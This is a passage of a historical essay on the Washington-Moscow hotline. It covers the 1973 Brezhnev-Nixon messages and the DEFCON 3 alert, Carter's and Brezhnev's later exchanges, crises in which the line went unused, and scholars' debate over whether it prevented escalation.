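However, according to Dobrynin's *Record of a Conversation with US President R. Nixon* (1973), Nixon told him on 30 October that he had deliberately not put full pressure on Israel over the truce, which suggests that Nixon had not simply been deceived. He said he would need that pressure later to force Israel into a final peace settlement, and did not want to antagonise Israel and its American supporters too early. Nixon may have been covering for Kissinger, or presenting his political weakness in Washington as a deliberate choice. In either case, Brezhnev had quickly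 received a firm promise from the one person entitled to give it, but the American government did not fully back it.

### The messages of 24 October

At 9:45 a.m. on 24 October, Kissinger told Dobrynin by telephone that "the madmen in the Middle East" had broken the ceasefire. He promised to pressure the Israelis and assured Dobrynin that he wanted to keep the lines of communication open, according to the National Security Archive.

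In another call that day, Dobrynin read out a message from Brezhnev saying that Israeli tanks and ships were attacking Egyptian forces near the Suez Canal, only hours after the second resolution. The Office of the Historian's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation* also records Kissinger's reply that the Americans had threatened Israel with a complete review of relations, including supplies, and that the president had personally called the Israeli ambassador in the last five minutes. Nixon had not made the call himself. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that he had asked Alexander Haig, by now the White House chief of staff, to call the ambassador, Dinitz, in Nixon's name, as he often did to give a demand more weight.

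In a written answer that reached the Soviet embassy at 1 p.m., Nixon told Brezhnev that Israel had stopped fighting. Soviet officials knew from their own information from Egypt that it had not. Johnson had also relied on unchecked Israeli assurances in 1967, but his government had been pressing Israel to stop.

| Washington time | Message | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October, 12:36 p.m. | Brezhnev complains of Israeli "treachery" | Hotline |
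| 23 October, 1:10 p.m. | Nixon promises to insist on the ceasefire | Hotline |
| 24 October, before 1 p.m. | Brezhnev reports new Israeli attacks | Dobrynin reads it to Kissinger by telephone |
| 24 October, 1 p.m. | Nixon says that Israel has stopped | Delivered to the Soviet embassy |
| 24 October, 10 p.m. | Brezhnev proposes a joint force and threatens to act alone | Almost certainly the Soviet embassy |
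| 25 October, 5:40 a.m. | Nixon replies | Delivered to the Soviet embassy |
| 25 October, later that day | Brezhnev agrees to joint observers | Dobrynin passes it to Kissinger |
| 26 October, 11:35 p.m. | Brezhnev asks for supplies for the Third Army | Hotline |
| 27 October, 1 a.m. | Nixon promises to take this up with Israel | Hotline |
| 27 October, 8:55 a.m. | Nixon reports that a convoy may pass | Hotline |

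### How Brezhnev's threat reached Washington

At 10 p.m. on 24 October the Americans received Brezhnev's fiercest letter, published as *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973). He wrote that Israeli troops had fought their way into the city of Suez and that this could not continue. He proposed that the two countries urgently send troops to Egypt together to enforce the ceasefire. If Nixon refused, the Soviet Union would urgently have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". He asked for an "immediate and clear reply".

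The documents suggest that Moscow did not send its 1973 threat to intervene over the hotline, although the Office of the Historian's short history of the war describes it as a hotline message. If the short history is right, Moscow used the link to threaten intervention twice, in 1967 and in 1973.

The markings on the documents suggest that the letter of 24 October was not sent over the hotline. The hotline messages of 23 and 26 October are both marked "Top Secret; Sensitive; Specat", the last word meaning that only selected staff could handle them. The first also has "HOTLINE" at the top. The letter has no classification marking, only a note of the hour at which it arrived. It is among the papers that passed between Dobrynin and Kissinger, but this proves little, because the same folder holds Brezhnev's hotline message of 26 October.

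The State Department's short history is probably mistaken in saying that Brezhnev's threat came over the hotline. Kissinger called the threat a letter in his memoirs, Burr lists it separately from Brezhnev's hotline protests, and Simon and Simon count no hotline traffic that day. Dobrynin had telephoned Brezhnev's earlier message to Kissinger, and Nixon's answers before and after the threat both went to the embassy. Perhaps the history's writer expected the most alarming message of the war to have come over the hotline.

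### Why Brezhnev wrote it

Kissinger thought Moscow was exploiting the Watergate scandal. Four days earlier, Nixon had fired the special prosecutor investigating him and forced out the two most senior officials of the Justice Department. "I don't think they would have taken on a functioning President," Kissinger told Haig at 10:20 p.m., and Haig agreed that the Soviets were taking advantage of the crisis.

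Soviet papers released since then suggest something less calculated. Radchenko (2018), in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, concludes that it was "simply a case of bad crisis management." Brezhnev was addicted to sleeping pills, which he combined with alcohol. In the full text of the essay, reprinted by Almendron, Radchenko describes him working almost around the clock while Sadat pleaded with him for help, sometimes in the middle of the night. When Brezhnev wrote to Nixon from his hunting lodge at Zavidovo, he also asked the Politburo to consider stationing Soviet warships off Tel Aviv or letting Egypt fire Soviet-supplied rockets deep into Israel. Someone in the leadership quietly stopped these plans.

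The Wilson Center's *Leonid Brezhnev's Daily Schedule, 20-29 October 1973* (1973) fits this account. It places Brezhnev at Zavidovo from 22 October until the morning of the 25th, so he was also there when he sent his first hotline complaint. On the 23rd he spoke by telephone with five senior colleagues, including the foreign minister and the head of the KGB. His secretaries recorded no conversations with anyone in the leadership on the 24th, though they may not have known of every call. The letter reached Washington at 5 a.m. Moscow time on the 25th.

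Simon and Simon, drawing on Israelyan, argue that Brezhnev still trusted Nixon enough to expect him to take the letter as a plea for joint action. Much of the letter fits that interpretation, since Brezhnev wrote that he valued the understanding between them and that sending troops together would be a good example of it. But he also wrote that he was speaking bluntly, and readers in Washington had to consider that he meant the sentence about unilateral steps.

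Kissinger offered Dobrynin another explanation on 30 October. He said that, according to an Egyptian envoy, Cairo knew about practically all of Brezhnev's messages to Nixon on the Middle East, and he blamed himself for not seeing at once that the harsh tone was meant less for Nixon than for Sadat. This explanation was convenient for Kissinger, who was speaking to the Soviet ambassador five days after an American nuclear alert, but it is plausible. Sadat was losing the war and would have wanted to see what Moscow was doing for him, and a letter written with him in mind may have sounded more threatening than Brezhnev intended.

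### DEFCON 3

Kissinger convened the government's senior security officials at about 10:30 p.m., without Nixon. In his memoirs, Nixon wrote that he had asked Kissinger and Haig to hold the meeting and plan a firm response. "Words were not making our point," he explained, "we needed action, even the shock of a military alert." Radchenko, by contrast, writes that Nixon was reportedly indisposed and that Kissinger and Haig decided not to wake him. Quandt, who attended most of this group's meetings during the war, writes that the officials decided "without Nixon's direct participation". Nixon may have approved a firm response in general terms beforehand, but he does not seem to have taken part in choosing the specific response.

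In the early hours of 25 October the officials put American forces around the world, including nuclear forces, on DEFCON 3, a raised level of readiness. The letter may not have been the only reason. JTA reported that declassified CIA papers show American intelligence had detected a Soviet ship that seemed to be carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt. Quandt recalls that sensors had picked up signs of nuclear material on Soviet ships passing through the Dardanelles, on the route from the Black Sea to the Mediterranean. Defence secretary James Schlesinger later said that this had concerned him but that he had thought it improbable.

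The officials also tried to remove the pretext for a Soviet intervention. At 11:55 p.m., according to the source notes in the Office of the Historian's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*, they sent Sadat a message in Nixon's name. Kissinger hoped it would lead Egypt to withdraw its invitation to Soviet troops. Brezhnev had asked for an immediate answer to his letter, but Nixon's reply did not reach the Soviet embassy until 5:40 a.m., seven hours and forty minutes after the letter had arrived.

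By then Dobrynin had learned of the alert from the radio. In *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft* (1973), he told Moscow that American stations, quoting Pentagon sources, were reporting an alert of bases and strategic forces in Europe and the United States. At first the stations gave no official reason for it.

Nobody in Washington used the hotline to explain the worldwide nuclear alert, although Johnson had used it in 1967 to explain the flight of eight aircraft. This was probably deliberate, because Kissinger wanted to shock the Soviet leaders, and a message calling the alert precautionary would have softened the shock.

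### The Soviet response

Dobrynin thought the White House was using the alert to distract attention from Israel's conduct and from Watergate, not to prepare for an attack. He expected it to claim later that it had stopped a Soviet intervention. He advised Moscow to accuse Washington publicly of stirring up nuclear hysteria and to demand an explanation under the 1973 agreement on preventing nuclear war. Above all, he did not want anyone to think the Soviet Union had given in.

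Brezhnev flew back from Zavidovo that morning and reached the Kremlin at 12:30 p.m. Moscow time. The Politburo began meeting at 12:45. Nixon's reply had reached the Soviet embassy in Washington only five minutes earlier, so the members probably knew about the alert but not the reply when they started their discussion.

They ignored most of Dobrynin's advice. The letter he gave Kissinger later that day did not mention the alert or repeat the threat. In it, Brezhnev disputed Nixon's renewed claim that Israel had stopped fighting, citing the bombing of Ismailia. He also announced that the Soviet Union had sent 70 people to Cairo to observe the ceasefire, and agreed to work with American observers. Kissinger was plainly pleased, according to Dobrynin's account of 25 October, also titled *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger* (1973). He said he had hoped for such a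 reaction but had not been completely sure of it.

The observers had also caused a dangerous misunderstanding that morning, when the Americans intercepted a Soviet diplomatic message that seemed to mean that Soviet troops were on their way to Cairo. Kissinger contacted Dobrynin at once, without using the hotline, and learned that the message referred only to a small group of ceasefire observers.

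It is uncertain whether the alert itself held the Soviet Union back. Radchenko thinks it had a sobering effect on Brezhnev. But the letter had said only that Moscow would consider acting alone, and Brezhnev's colleagues had already blocked his more aggressive ideas. According to Simon and Simon, the alert and the slow reply also deepened Brezhnev's doubts about whether he could trust Nixon.

On 25 October the Security Council adopted Resolution 340, which called for a ceasefire, a return to the positions of 22 October, and UN observers and peacekeepers. Israel accepted it. The UN force would include no troops from the Council's permanent members, which ruled out both Soviet and American contingents.

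### Supplies for the Third Army, 26–27 October

The risk of a clash between the superpowers had fallen sharply, but Egypt's Third Army was still surrounded and short of food, water and medicine. Its surrender would be a humiliating defeat for Egypt and its Soviet patron. At a press conference on 26 October, Nixon described one of Brezhnev's letters and took a hard line towards Moscow.

That night Brezhnev returned to the Kremlin at 10:45 p.m. Moscow time for a Politburo meeting about the Middle East, and left at 4:25 a.m. The hotline message began to arrive in Washington shortly after 9 p.m. (just after 4 a.m. in Moscow), so he probably sent it at the end of the meeting or soon after. Unlike the letter he had written at Zavidovo, it probably had his colleagues' agreement. His secretaries listed Nixon among the people he spoke to by telephone on 26 October, perhaps because they counted the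 hotline message as a call.

The White House Situation Room logged the message at 11:35 p.m., about two and a half hours after it began to arrive. A teleprinter could have printed thousands of words in that time, so the logged time may be when the translation was finished, or there may have been trouble on the line.

Brezhnev asked Nixon to let non-military supplies reach the Third Army and to get UN observers into place quickly. He said he was surprised by the alert and dismayed by the public pressure on his country. He warned that further delay would cause "the most serious doubt" about American motives, but made no new threat.

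The White House sent the Pentagon an answer for transmission at 1 a.m. In *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, Nixon promised to raise the supplies with Israel urgently and to try to have a response by late afternoon. He reported that the first UN troops had flown in from Cyprus. He also defended the alert by quoting Brezhnev's threat of 24 October and writing, "These are serious words and were taken seriously here in Washington."

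The American message misquoted Brezhnev. He had written of what would follow if Nixon found it impossible to act "jointly" with him, but the message replaced "jointly" with "promptly". Joint action was Brezhnev's main request, though nothing suggests that the mistake did any harm.

At 8:55 a.m. Nixon wrote again to say that Israel had agreed to let a convoy through to the Third Army and that the fighting was almost over. He hoped Moscow and Washington would continue to work closely together. Later that morning Scowcroft sent Dobrynin copies of both American messages, so the embassy also had the texts within hours.

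### Whether the last messages helped

Kissinger would very likely have pressed Israel even without Brezhnev's message, though it may have added to the American pressure or made him act sooner. Israel gave way within about twelve hours of Brezhnev's request, but Kissinger had been in touch with the Israeli ambassador and the Egyptians all day on 26 October, before the message arrived. He also had his own reasons for saving the Third Army. Its defeat would have ruined his chance of drawing Sadat towards the United States, and it might have brought the Soviet Union back to the point of intervening. Quandt describes the American pressure over food and water as part of the easing of tension that followed the alert.

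There is little sign that the exchange reassured the Soviet leaders. On 28 October, the day after Nixon's last hotline message, Brezhnev wrote to him of a "crisis of confidence" between them. He blamed it partly on the past week's messages, which included the hotline exchanges and letters sent through the embassy.

Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, was even more suspicious. In *Personal Letter from the Head of the KGB, Yurii Andropov* (1973), written to Brezhnev on 29 October, he said that almost every morning for two weeks Washington had assured Moscow it was doing all it could to end the crisis. In the afternoon Sadat would summon the Soviet ambassador, report a catastrophe at the front and demand help. Andropov called this "a kind of sabotage", meant to exhaust the Soviet leaders, and Brezhnev in particular. He was right that American assurances and events at the front kept contradicting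 each other, though his theory of a plot was far-fetched. After this had happened enough times, he stopped believing the assurances were even partly sincere.

At Camp David on 30 October, Dobrynin read Nixon the passage about the crisis of confidence, and the president seemed struck by it. *Memorandum for the President's File by Secretary of State Kissinger* (1973) records that the letter blamed Israeli deceit. Dobrynin noticed that Kissinger became gloomy at the suggestion that someone had been giving Nixon false information. Nixon defended the alert without much energy. As Dobrynin was leaving, Nixon told him that the Americans had perhaps "got a little carried away", and that he would never allow a real confrontation with the Soviet Union while he was alive and in office.

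## Other messages, and crises in which the line stayed silent

After October 1973 there is no well-documented use of the hotline for more than three years. Jimmy Carter, who became president in January 1977, started six exchanges in four years, more than any other leader on record. None of them concerned a direct confrontation between the superpowers. Brezhnev began another exchange in June 1982, after Israel invaded Lebanon. In several better-known crises, including the war scare of 1983, neither side seems to have used the line.

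### The known uses

The table lists the exchanges between 1963 and 1991 for which there is a text, an archival record or a reasonably specific account.

| Date | First sender | Subject | Messages | Text public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1967 | Kosygin | Six-Day War | 19 | Yes |
| December 1971 | Nixon | Indo-Pakistani war | 2 | Yes |
| October 1973 | Brezhnev | Arab-Israeli war | 8 | Mostly |
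| March 1977 | Carter | Arms talks | 1 | Yes |
| October 1978 | Carter | Civil war in Lebanon | 2 | Yes |
| February 1979 | Carter | China's attack on Vietnam | 2 | Yes |
| September 1979 | Carter | Soviet brigade in Cuba | 2 or 3 | Two |
| December 1979 | Carter | Invasion of Afghanistan | 2 | Yes |
| December 1980 | Carter | Unrest in Poland | 1 or 2 | One |
| June 1982 | Brezhnev | Israeli invasion of Lebanon | 3 | Yes |
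| 1986 | Gorbachev | Handwritten letter to Reagan | 1 | Unclear |

Documents support the first ten rows. For the Carter years, Simon and Simon, in *Emotion norm violations in small communities* (2024), list ten messages and suspect two more, one about Cuba and one about Poland. They infer the last two from references in other sources and have not found the texts. They earlier counted eleven Cold War episodes, one more than these documents support. Gorbachev's letter could be the eleventh, but the evidence that it went over the hotline is thinner, and Simon and Simon may have meant another episode.

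The public list of crises in which the line was used has grown slowly. In September 1985 the Associated Press named only four, those of 1967, 1971, 1973 and 1979, which former presidents had revealed. It also mentioned an unconfirmed report from 1983 that Moscow had used the line to urge Washington to keep its retaliatory air strikes within Lebanon, because Soviet advisers were manning Syrian positions just across the border. Some popular lists add the Turkish invasion of Cyprus in 1974 and the Gulf War of 1991, but they give no sender or text for either, so the table omits both. By the time of the Gulf crisis, the two presidents could also speak by telephone.

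Many of the Carter messages became public only decades later, so there may be messages from the 1980s still unknown outside government. Even so, real messages were rare. Those in the table total just over forty in 28 years, while in 1985 the operators exchanged a test message every hour. Test messages included the rules of golf from the Pentagon and an essay on ancient devices for lifting water from Moscow.

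### Kennedy's assassination and the Apollo flights

Howard Patrick, a linguist who helped operate the first American terminal, said in 2014 that its first real message was the official notice to Moscow that Kennedy had been assassinated. eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool* repeats his account. If he was right, the line was first used less than three months after it opened. Simon and Simon, however, say that Soviet and American leaders first used it during the Six-Day War.

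Both statements could be true if officials sent the news on their own authority, since it would not have been a message between leaders. Patrick was well placed to know, but he was speaking half a century later. A teleprinter message would have left a printed copy in each capital, and neither seems to have surfaced.

The eNCA article also says that Johnson sent Moscow updates on the Apollo missions. The evidence for this is no better, but if it is true, Johnson did in a small way follow Kosygin's suggestion at Glassboro that he use the line outside crises.

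### Carter's letter on arms talks, March 1977

Carter used the hotline for ordinary diplomacy six weeks after taking office. By his own account in the State Department's *January–May 1977*, he had proposed much deeper cuts in nuclear weapons than the two sides had discussed at Vladivostok under his predecessor, Gerald Ford. On 25 February Brezhnev replied angrily through regular channels, accusing Carter of making deliberately unacceptable proposals and objecting to American interference in Soviet affairs over human rights.

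Carter replied over the hotline on 4 March. He complained about Brezhnev's sharp tone but kept the rest of the letter hopeful, as his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, had advised. He knew the line was not meant for such letters, because officials had briefed him on it in January as part of the procedures for foreign emergencies. The letter did not meet their criteria for a hotline message.

Simon and Simon think Carter hoped that the line's association with trust would bring Brezhnev back to a friendlier tone. He can hardly have chosen it for speed. In a note accompanying the Soviet embassy's copy of the letter, Dobrynin recorded that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had handed him the text the next morning (Carter, 1977, *Letter, President Carter to Secretary Brezhnev*).

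The letter alarmed officials in Moscow, who expected a hotline message to mean an emergency. They privately asked Carter not to use the line this way again. Brezhnev's reply of 15 March was more businesslike, and he sent it through Dobrynin, who took it to Vance on the 16th. Simon and Simon interpret this choice of channel as a tacit rebuke, though it may have been routine, since arms talks normally went that way. The private request is better evidence that the Soviets objected.

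They had good reason to, because using the hotline conveys urgency only if leaders seldom use it. Each routine letter sent over it makes the next message a little easier to mistake for routine.

### Lebanon, Vietnam and Cuba

Carter's next message was better received. On 5 October 1978 he asked Brezhnev to help end the fighting in Lebanon's civil war. He admitted that Washington had difficulty influencing Syria, whose troops were involved, and asked Brezhnev to speak to its president, Hafez al-Assad. Brezhnev replied warmly the next day and asked Carter to restrain Israel in return. Diplomats were already doing much the same work. According to the Office of the Historian, Vance wrote to the Israeli defence minister on 6 October about Israel's involvement. In Moscow that day, the American diplomat Jack Matlock said Washington was ready to go to the Security Council at once if the fighting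 did not stop.

In February 1979 China attacked Vietnam, a Soviet ally, two weeks after the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping had ended a visit to the United States. Carter wanted to assure Brezhnev that he had not conspired with Deng, and in the State Department's *Record of a National Security Council Meeting* he says that his message shows this. *Message From President Carter to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev* does not show it, because Carter never explicitly denied having known of the attack or agreed to it. He condemned the attack together with Vietnam's earlier invasion of Cambodia and reported that he had urged China to withdraw.

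In a passage included in the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, Brezhnev recalled Deng's visit and asked, "And is this simple coincidence?" He told Carter to address his appeals for restraint to China. Carter's aim had been close to the hotline's original purpose. He had left out an explicit denial, though one might not have convinced Brezhnev either.

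The exchange of September 1979 was worse. American intelligence had reported discovering a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba that had in fact been there since 1962. Carter's advisers told him privately that American intelligence had overlooked it and that the Soviets had not deceived anyone. Carter nevertheless wrote to Brezhnev on 25 September that the American concern was genuine, and asked him to accept proposals that would have meant withdrawing the troops. Two days later the Politburo approved a reply, which is in the Wilson Center's *CPSU CC Politburo Decision with Brezhnev-Carter Hotline Correspondence* (1979). At the meeting Brezhnev called the brigade a story the Americans had dreamed up. He wrote to Carter that the Soviet Union had a training centre in Cuba and would keep it there.

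Brezhnev himself did not start any hotline exchanges in these years, even when he had a more serious reason to. In late 1978 he worried about reports that the United States might intervene militarily in Iran, which bordered the Soviet Union. He raised this in an ordinary private letter, published as *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Carter*.

### Afghanistan, December 1979

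The Soviet leadership voted on 12 December 1979 to intervene in Afghanistan, according to an introduction to Andropov and Gromyko's *Politbiuro Report on Afghanistan* (1979). Troops entered the country on 25 December. Two days later they stormed the palace in Kabul, killed the Afghan leader, Hafizullah Amin, and replaced him with Babrak Karmal.

UPI (1979) reported that Carter sent his protest over the hotline on Friday 28 December and received an answer early on Saturday. Soviet papers date both messages to the 29th. The dates are consistent if Carter's message left Washington late on Friday, when it was already Saturday in Moscow.

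Carter (1979) called the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan "a clear threat to the peace" and warned that it could be a lasting turning point in US-Soviet relations. He rejected the Soviet claim that Afghan leaders had asked for the troops. He wrote that the invasion would damage relations between the two countries throughout the world unless Brezhnev drew back.

The Politburo approved the answer on 29 December, as the University of Maryland's *Reply to an appeal of President Carter about the issue of Afghanistan* (1979) records. Brezhnev rejected Carter's whole assessment and said the troops would leave once Afghanistan no longer needed them. Carter had complained that Moscow did not consult him before the invasion, so Brezhnev asked whether Carter had consulted Moscow before gathering warships near Iran. Carter wrote that "the leaders who 'requested' SU presence were assassinated" beside the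 claim that the Afghans had invited the troops.

The exchange had no visible effect on the invasion. UPI reported that the Soviet airlift was continuing, though at a reduced rate, after at least 350 flights since Christmas Day. The last Soviet troops did not leave until 1989. Carter's message came sixteen days after the Politburo's decision. Moscow had already installed a new government by then, and withdrawing would have meant abandoning it. Vance later said the American aim was to make Moscow "pay a price for its brutal invasion", which suggests that Carter's advisers did not expect a message to reverse it.

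The message signaled how seriously Carter took the matter, but it is hard to see what using the hotline added. News of it reached the papers within a day. On 31 December Carter discussed Brezhnev's answer on television and called it false. That also weakened the line as a private channel, since a leader who expects his reply to be discussed on television has reason to write it for the public.

### Poland, December 1980

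Carter sent his last known hotline message, of 134 words, on 3 December 1980. Solidarity, an independent trade union, was challenging Poland's communist government, and Washington feared a Soviet invasion. Carter told Brezhnev that he was about to make a public statement about Poland. He promised not to exploit events there against legitimate Soviet security interests, and warned that using force would badly damage relations. Brzezinski had argued for using the hotline by pointing out that "we had used the hotline before in non-crisis situations", so the 1977 letter had become a precedent.

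Brezhnev did not answer. Simon and Simon argue that he had replied to Carter's earlier messages in order to preserve the hotline, and could now safely ignore a president who had just lost an election. They may be right, but the message was a short notice of a public statement and hardly needed a reply. Soviet troops did not invade Poland, but we can't tell from Brezhnev's silence whether the message had anything to do with that.

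### Lebanon, June 1982

On 5 June 1982 the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, told his ministers that President Reagan had asked Israel not to make the situation in the Middle East worse, and that Israel could not agree. He said Israeli forces would advance only 40 kilometres and then cease fire, according to *The American-Israeli Dialogue at the Start of the First Lebanon War* (Shalom, 2022). The next day Israel invaded Lebanon to attack the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). Syrian troops were also in the country.

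Moscow transmitted Brezhnev's first message between 4:02 and 4:16 a.m. Washington time on 9 June. In *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Reagan*, he accused Israel of defying the Security Council and asked Reagan to stop it, warning that otherwise "the consequences may prove unpredictable". He added that the region lay close to the Soviet Union's southern borders and that Moscow would act in the interests of its own and international security. His warning was much vaguer than Kosygin's threat of 10 June 1967.

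Reagan was travelling in Europe when Brezhnev's message arrived on 9 June 1982, the same day Israeli aircraft destroyed Syria's anti-aircraft missiles in Lebanon's Bekaa valley. Reagan's reply left Washington at 2:20 p.m. that day, ten hours after the message arrived, according to the source notes in the State Department's *Soviet Union, January 1981–January 1983*. In 1967 Johnson had answered Kosygin's first message in about an hour.

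Brezhnev wrote again on 10 June. This message was milder than his first, even though the Syrians had suffered heavy losses in between. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Haig to President Reagan*, Haig found no "hint of threat or bluster" in it. But Brezhnev accused Reagan's envoy, Philip Habib, of obstructing peace, and he repeated a Soviet media charge that Washington had known of the invasion in advance.

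Haig did not take the mild tone for weakness, because he expected Moscow to start replacing Syria's lost weapons almost immediately. But he was struck by how little the Soviets had done for their allies during the fighting. They had not mounted a major resupply effort or dramatically changed the readiness of their forces. Reagan therefore had little reason to treat the first message as a warning of intervention.

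Reagan sent his next answer through the embassy. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* contains the text, which an American diplomat delivered to the Soviet foreign ministry on 13 June. Reagan rejected both of Brezhnev's accusations and asked him to restrain Syria and the PLO. He said Israel had announced a ceasefire from noon on 11 June and, after fighting with the PLO continued, had agreed to another for the evening of 12 June. With a ceasefire in place, Reagan had less need of the hotline.

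Reagan told Brezhnev that the first ceasefire had come "at my urging". He had reason to want the credit, but there is independent evidence that he pressed Israel. JTA reported that he asked Begin in a message for an immediate ceasefire and an Israeli withdrawal, and that Begin replied after a two-and-a-half-hour meeting with the American ambassador. Israel also had its own reasons to stop. It had beaten the Syrians, and Begin was reportedly willing to discuss a ceasefire with them, though not with the PLO.

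Brezhnev's messages may have made Reagan press Israel harder, but Reagan had been urging restraint before the invasion began. The ceasefires did not last, and Israel besieged Beirut that summer. When Reagan offered American troops to help PLO fighters leave the city, Brezhnev sent a warning against it through Dobrynin.

### Czechoslovakia, 1968

A hotline helps only if someone recognises a danger and wants to discuss it with the other side. When Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20–21 August 1968, Moscow wanted to inform Washington but not to discuss the invasion. Dobrynin went to the White House that evening and read Johnson a message saying that the troops were entering at the Czechoslovak government's request and that American interests were not at stake.

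There is no sign that either leader used the hotline. An ambassador could deliver the reassurance in person and see how Johnson took it. Johnson did not intend to fight for Czechoslovakia, so he had no military move to explain to Moscow. A protest over the hotline would have reached Brezhnev after the troops had started moving, as Carter's did in 1979.

### The Korean airliner and Able Archer, 1983

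On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. A hotline message would have been useful while the airliner was off course, but Soviet air defence officers were handling the intruder as a military matter, and Reagan did not know that anything was wrong. Afterwards neither government had much interest in a private exchange. American officials denounced the attack in public, while Moscow at first denied shooting the aircraft down. The foreign ministers quarrelled over it in Madrid a week later.

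In 1985 the Associated Press suggested that one side could use the hotline's new fax machines to warn the other about a plane that had strayed off course. A leader would still have to know about the plane in time. The same year the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union agreed to connect their air traffic control centres in the North Pacific, so that controllers could ask each other directly about a lost aircraft.

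In Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, officers practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The CIA (1997) later judged that the superpowers did not face each other anywhere that year in a crisis likely to escalate into nuclear war. But records in the National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* (2025) show that Soviet military leaders genuinely feared a surprise attack. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, warned in a later analysis that the exercise could have led to "a potentially disastrous situation". Both judgements can be true, because there was no open dispute between the superpowers.

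This also explains why a hotline was of little use. The Americans knew they were running an exercise and did not realise how frightened the Soviets were, so they had no reason to explain it. The Soviets had reason to ask whether an attack was coming, but they could not have trusted a denial, a problem CIA analysts had foreseen in 1961. Asking would also have alerted a real attacker that Moscow was on its guard. Yuri Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was also seriously ill. Western governments learned about the fear largely through spies, above all Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who worked for British intelligence.

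### Chernobyl, 1986

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. Soviet officials recognised at least part of the danger but did not want to tell foreigners about it. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout on 28 April, and Moscow made a brief public announcement that evening. The United States offered help through diplomats.

No known record shows a hotline message about the Chernobyl accident. The 1971 accidents agreement covered nuclear weapons but not power stations, and there was little risk that Washington would mistake a burning reactor for an attack. The Soviet Union's neighbours most needed a warning, and a line to Washington would not have reached them. In September 1986 governments adopted a convention that requires countries to give early notice, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, of nuclear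 accidents whose effects might cross borders.

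## Whether the hotline prevented escalation

No published document shows that a leader who was preparing to escalate held back because of a hotline message. Scholars nevertheless disagree about what the line achieved, partly because some judge it by the nuclear war it might one day prevent and others by the forty or so messages that leaders sent.

### Insurance against war by mistake

Most writers on arms control, including Schelling and Desmond Ball, treat the hotline as a guard against war by accident or miscalculation. Schelling wrote in 1966, in a passage that Miller quotes, that probably no measure mattered more to arms control than making sure enemies could still communicate after war broke out. Ball called the cost of a better hotline "virtually insignificant" and its usefulness in a nuclear exchange "incalculable".

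This is an argument for keeping the hotline as insurance. A cheap line is worth having if there is even a small chance that it will stop a catastrophe, and decades without one don't count against it. But the argument isn't evidence that the line has already prevented anything. According to *Close Calls* (Taylor and Bean, 2022), which reviews ideas about nuclear hotlines, Ball himself observed that two of the line's three official functions, controlling escalation and ending a war, had never been tested in practice.

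There is little evidence about accidents and false alarms either. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the Soviet military did not use the hotline to ask whether the United States had launched any. In 1980 an American missile exploded near Damascus, Arkansas, and Ball describes a controversy over whether officials should have used the hotline to tell Moscow. The messages about the USS *Liberty* in June 1967 are the only well-documented case in which a leader used the hotline to explain a military move that could have looked like an attack.

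Haraldur Egilsson, who wrote the Clingendael paper on hotlines, gives the line more credit in that war. In a sentence that Taylor and Bean quote, he says it "lived up to expectations" and cleared up misunderstandings that could otherwise have led to escalation. This fits the *Liberty* exchange well but 10 June less well, because Johnson's advisers understood Kosygin's threat over Syria, in which he said what he wanted and what he might do.

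### A line that also carries threats

Miller thinks the hotline is worth having but calls it simply a conduit for messages that can calm or inflame a crisis. He cites hostile uses such as Kosygin's threat, Nixon's pressure in 1971 and Carter's protest over Afghanistan. He concludes that the hotline "at one critical moment, intensified the crisis" on 10 June 1967.

Miller relies partly on McNamara, who remembered Kosygin writing, in effect, "if you want war, you will get war". McNamara wrote that Johnson thought a tough stance was necessary and moved the fleet. Johnson's written replies were much milder than this suggests, and the fleet order probably came too late to influence Moscow. But Kosygin's message plainly alarmed the officials in the Situation Room, so Miller is right that it raised the tension in Washington.

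June 1967 offers a rough test of whether a message had more effect because it came over the hotline. Soviet officials checked the false reports of American air attacks only after Johnson had complained over the hotline. Simon and Simon, citing the historian Michael Oren, write that Kosygin rejected the charge when the Egyptian ambassador in Moscow repeated it. Kosygin said that Soviet intelligence had noticed nothing unusual and that Johnson "had personally warranted against such interference".

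Johnson's personal assurance therefore had some influence on Kosygin. But Johnson could have given it in a letter, and Kosygin had his own intelligence to support it, so the episode is only weak evidence that the hotline itself made the difference.

### Urgency and prestige

Other scholars think that using the hotline sends a message in itself. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote in 1970 that it could add emphasis, and Egilsson wrote that merely activating the line could convey urgency. Nixon's tape of 12 December 1971 supports them on the sender's side, since he asked whether the hotline would make the matter more urgent to the Russians. Carter's letter of March 1977 is better evidence of the effect on recipients, since it alarmed Soviet officials even though it dealt only with arms talks.

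A message's urgency could ease a crisis or escalate it, because a leader who takes the message more seriously may answer sooner but may also put forces on alert.

Egilsson also argues that governments since 1962 have increasingly valued hotlines for prestige rather than usefulness in crises, according to Clingendael's summary of his paper. His argument is about hotlines in general, and their spread supports it. France got its own line to Moscow in 1966, and Britain agreed on one in 1967. That July, John Biggs-Davison, a member of Parliament, asked the prime minister whether it was true that he had not used his hotline to Kosygin during the Middle East crisis. The prime minister replied that Soviet technicians had recently come to Britain, according to Hansard (1967), the record of parliamentary debates. The question implied that a leader with a hotline should have played a part in the crisis.

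The United States and India set up a line in 2015 although they had no real history of military conflict. Miller notes that Peter Lavoy, an adviser to President Barack Obama, described it as a secure link between "two very close partners" rather than a crisis line.

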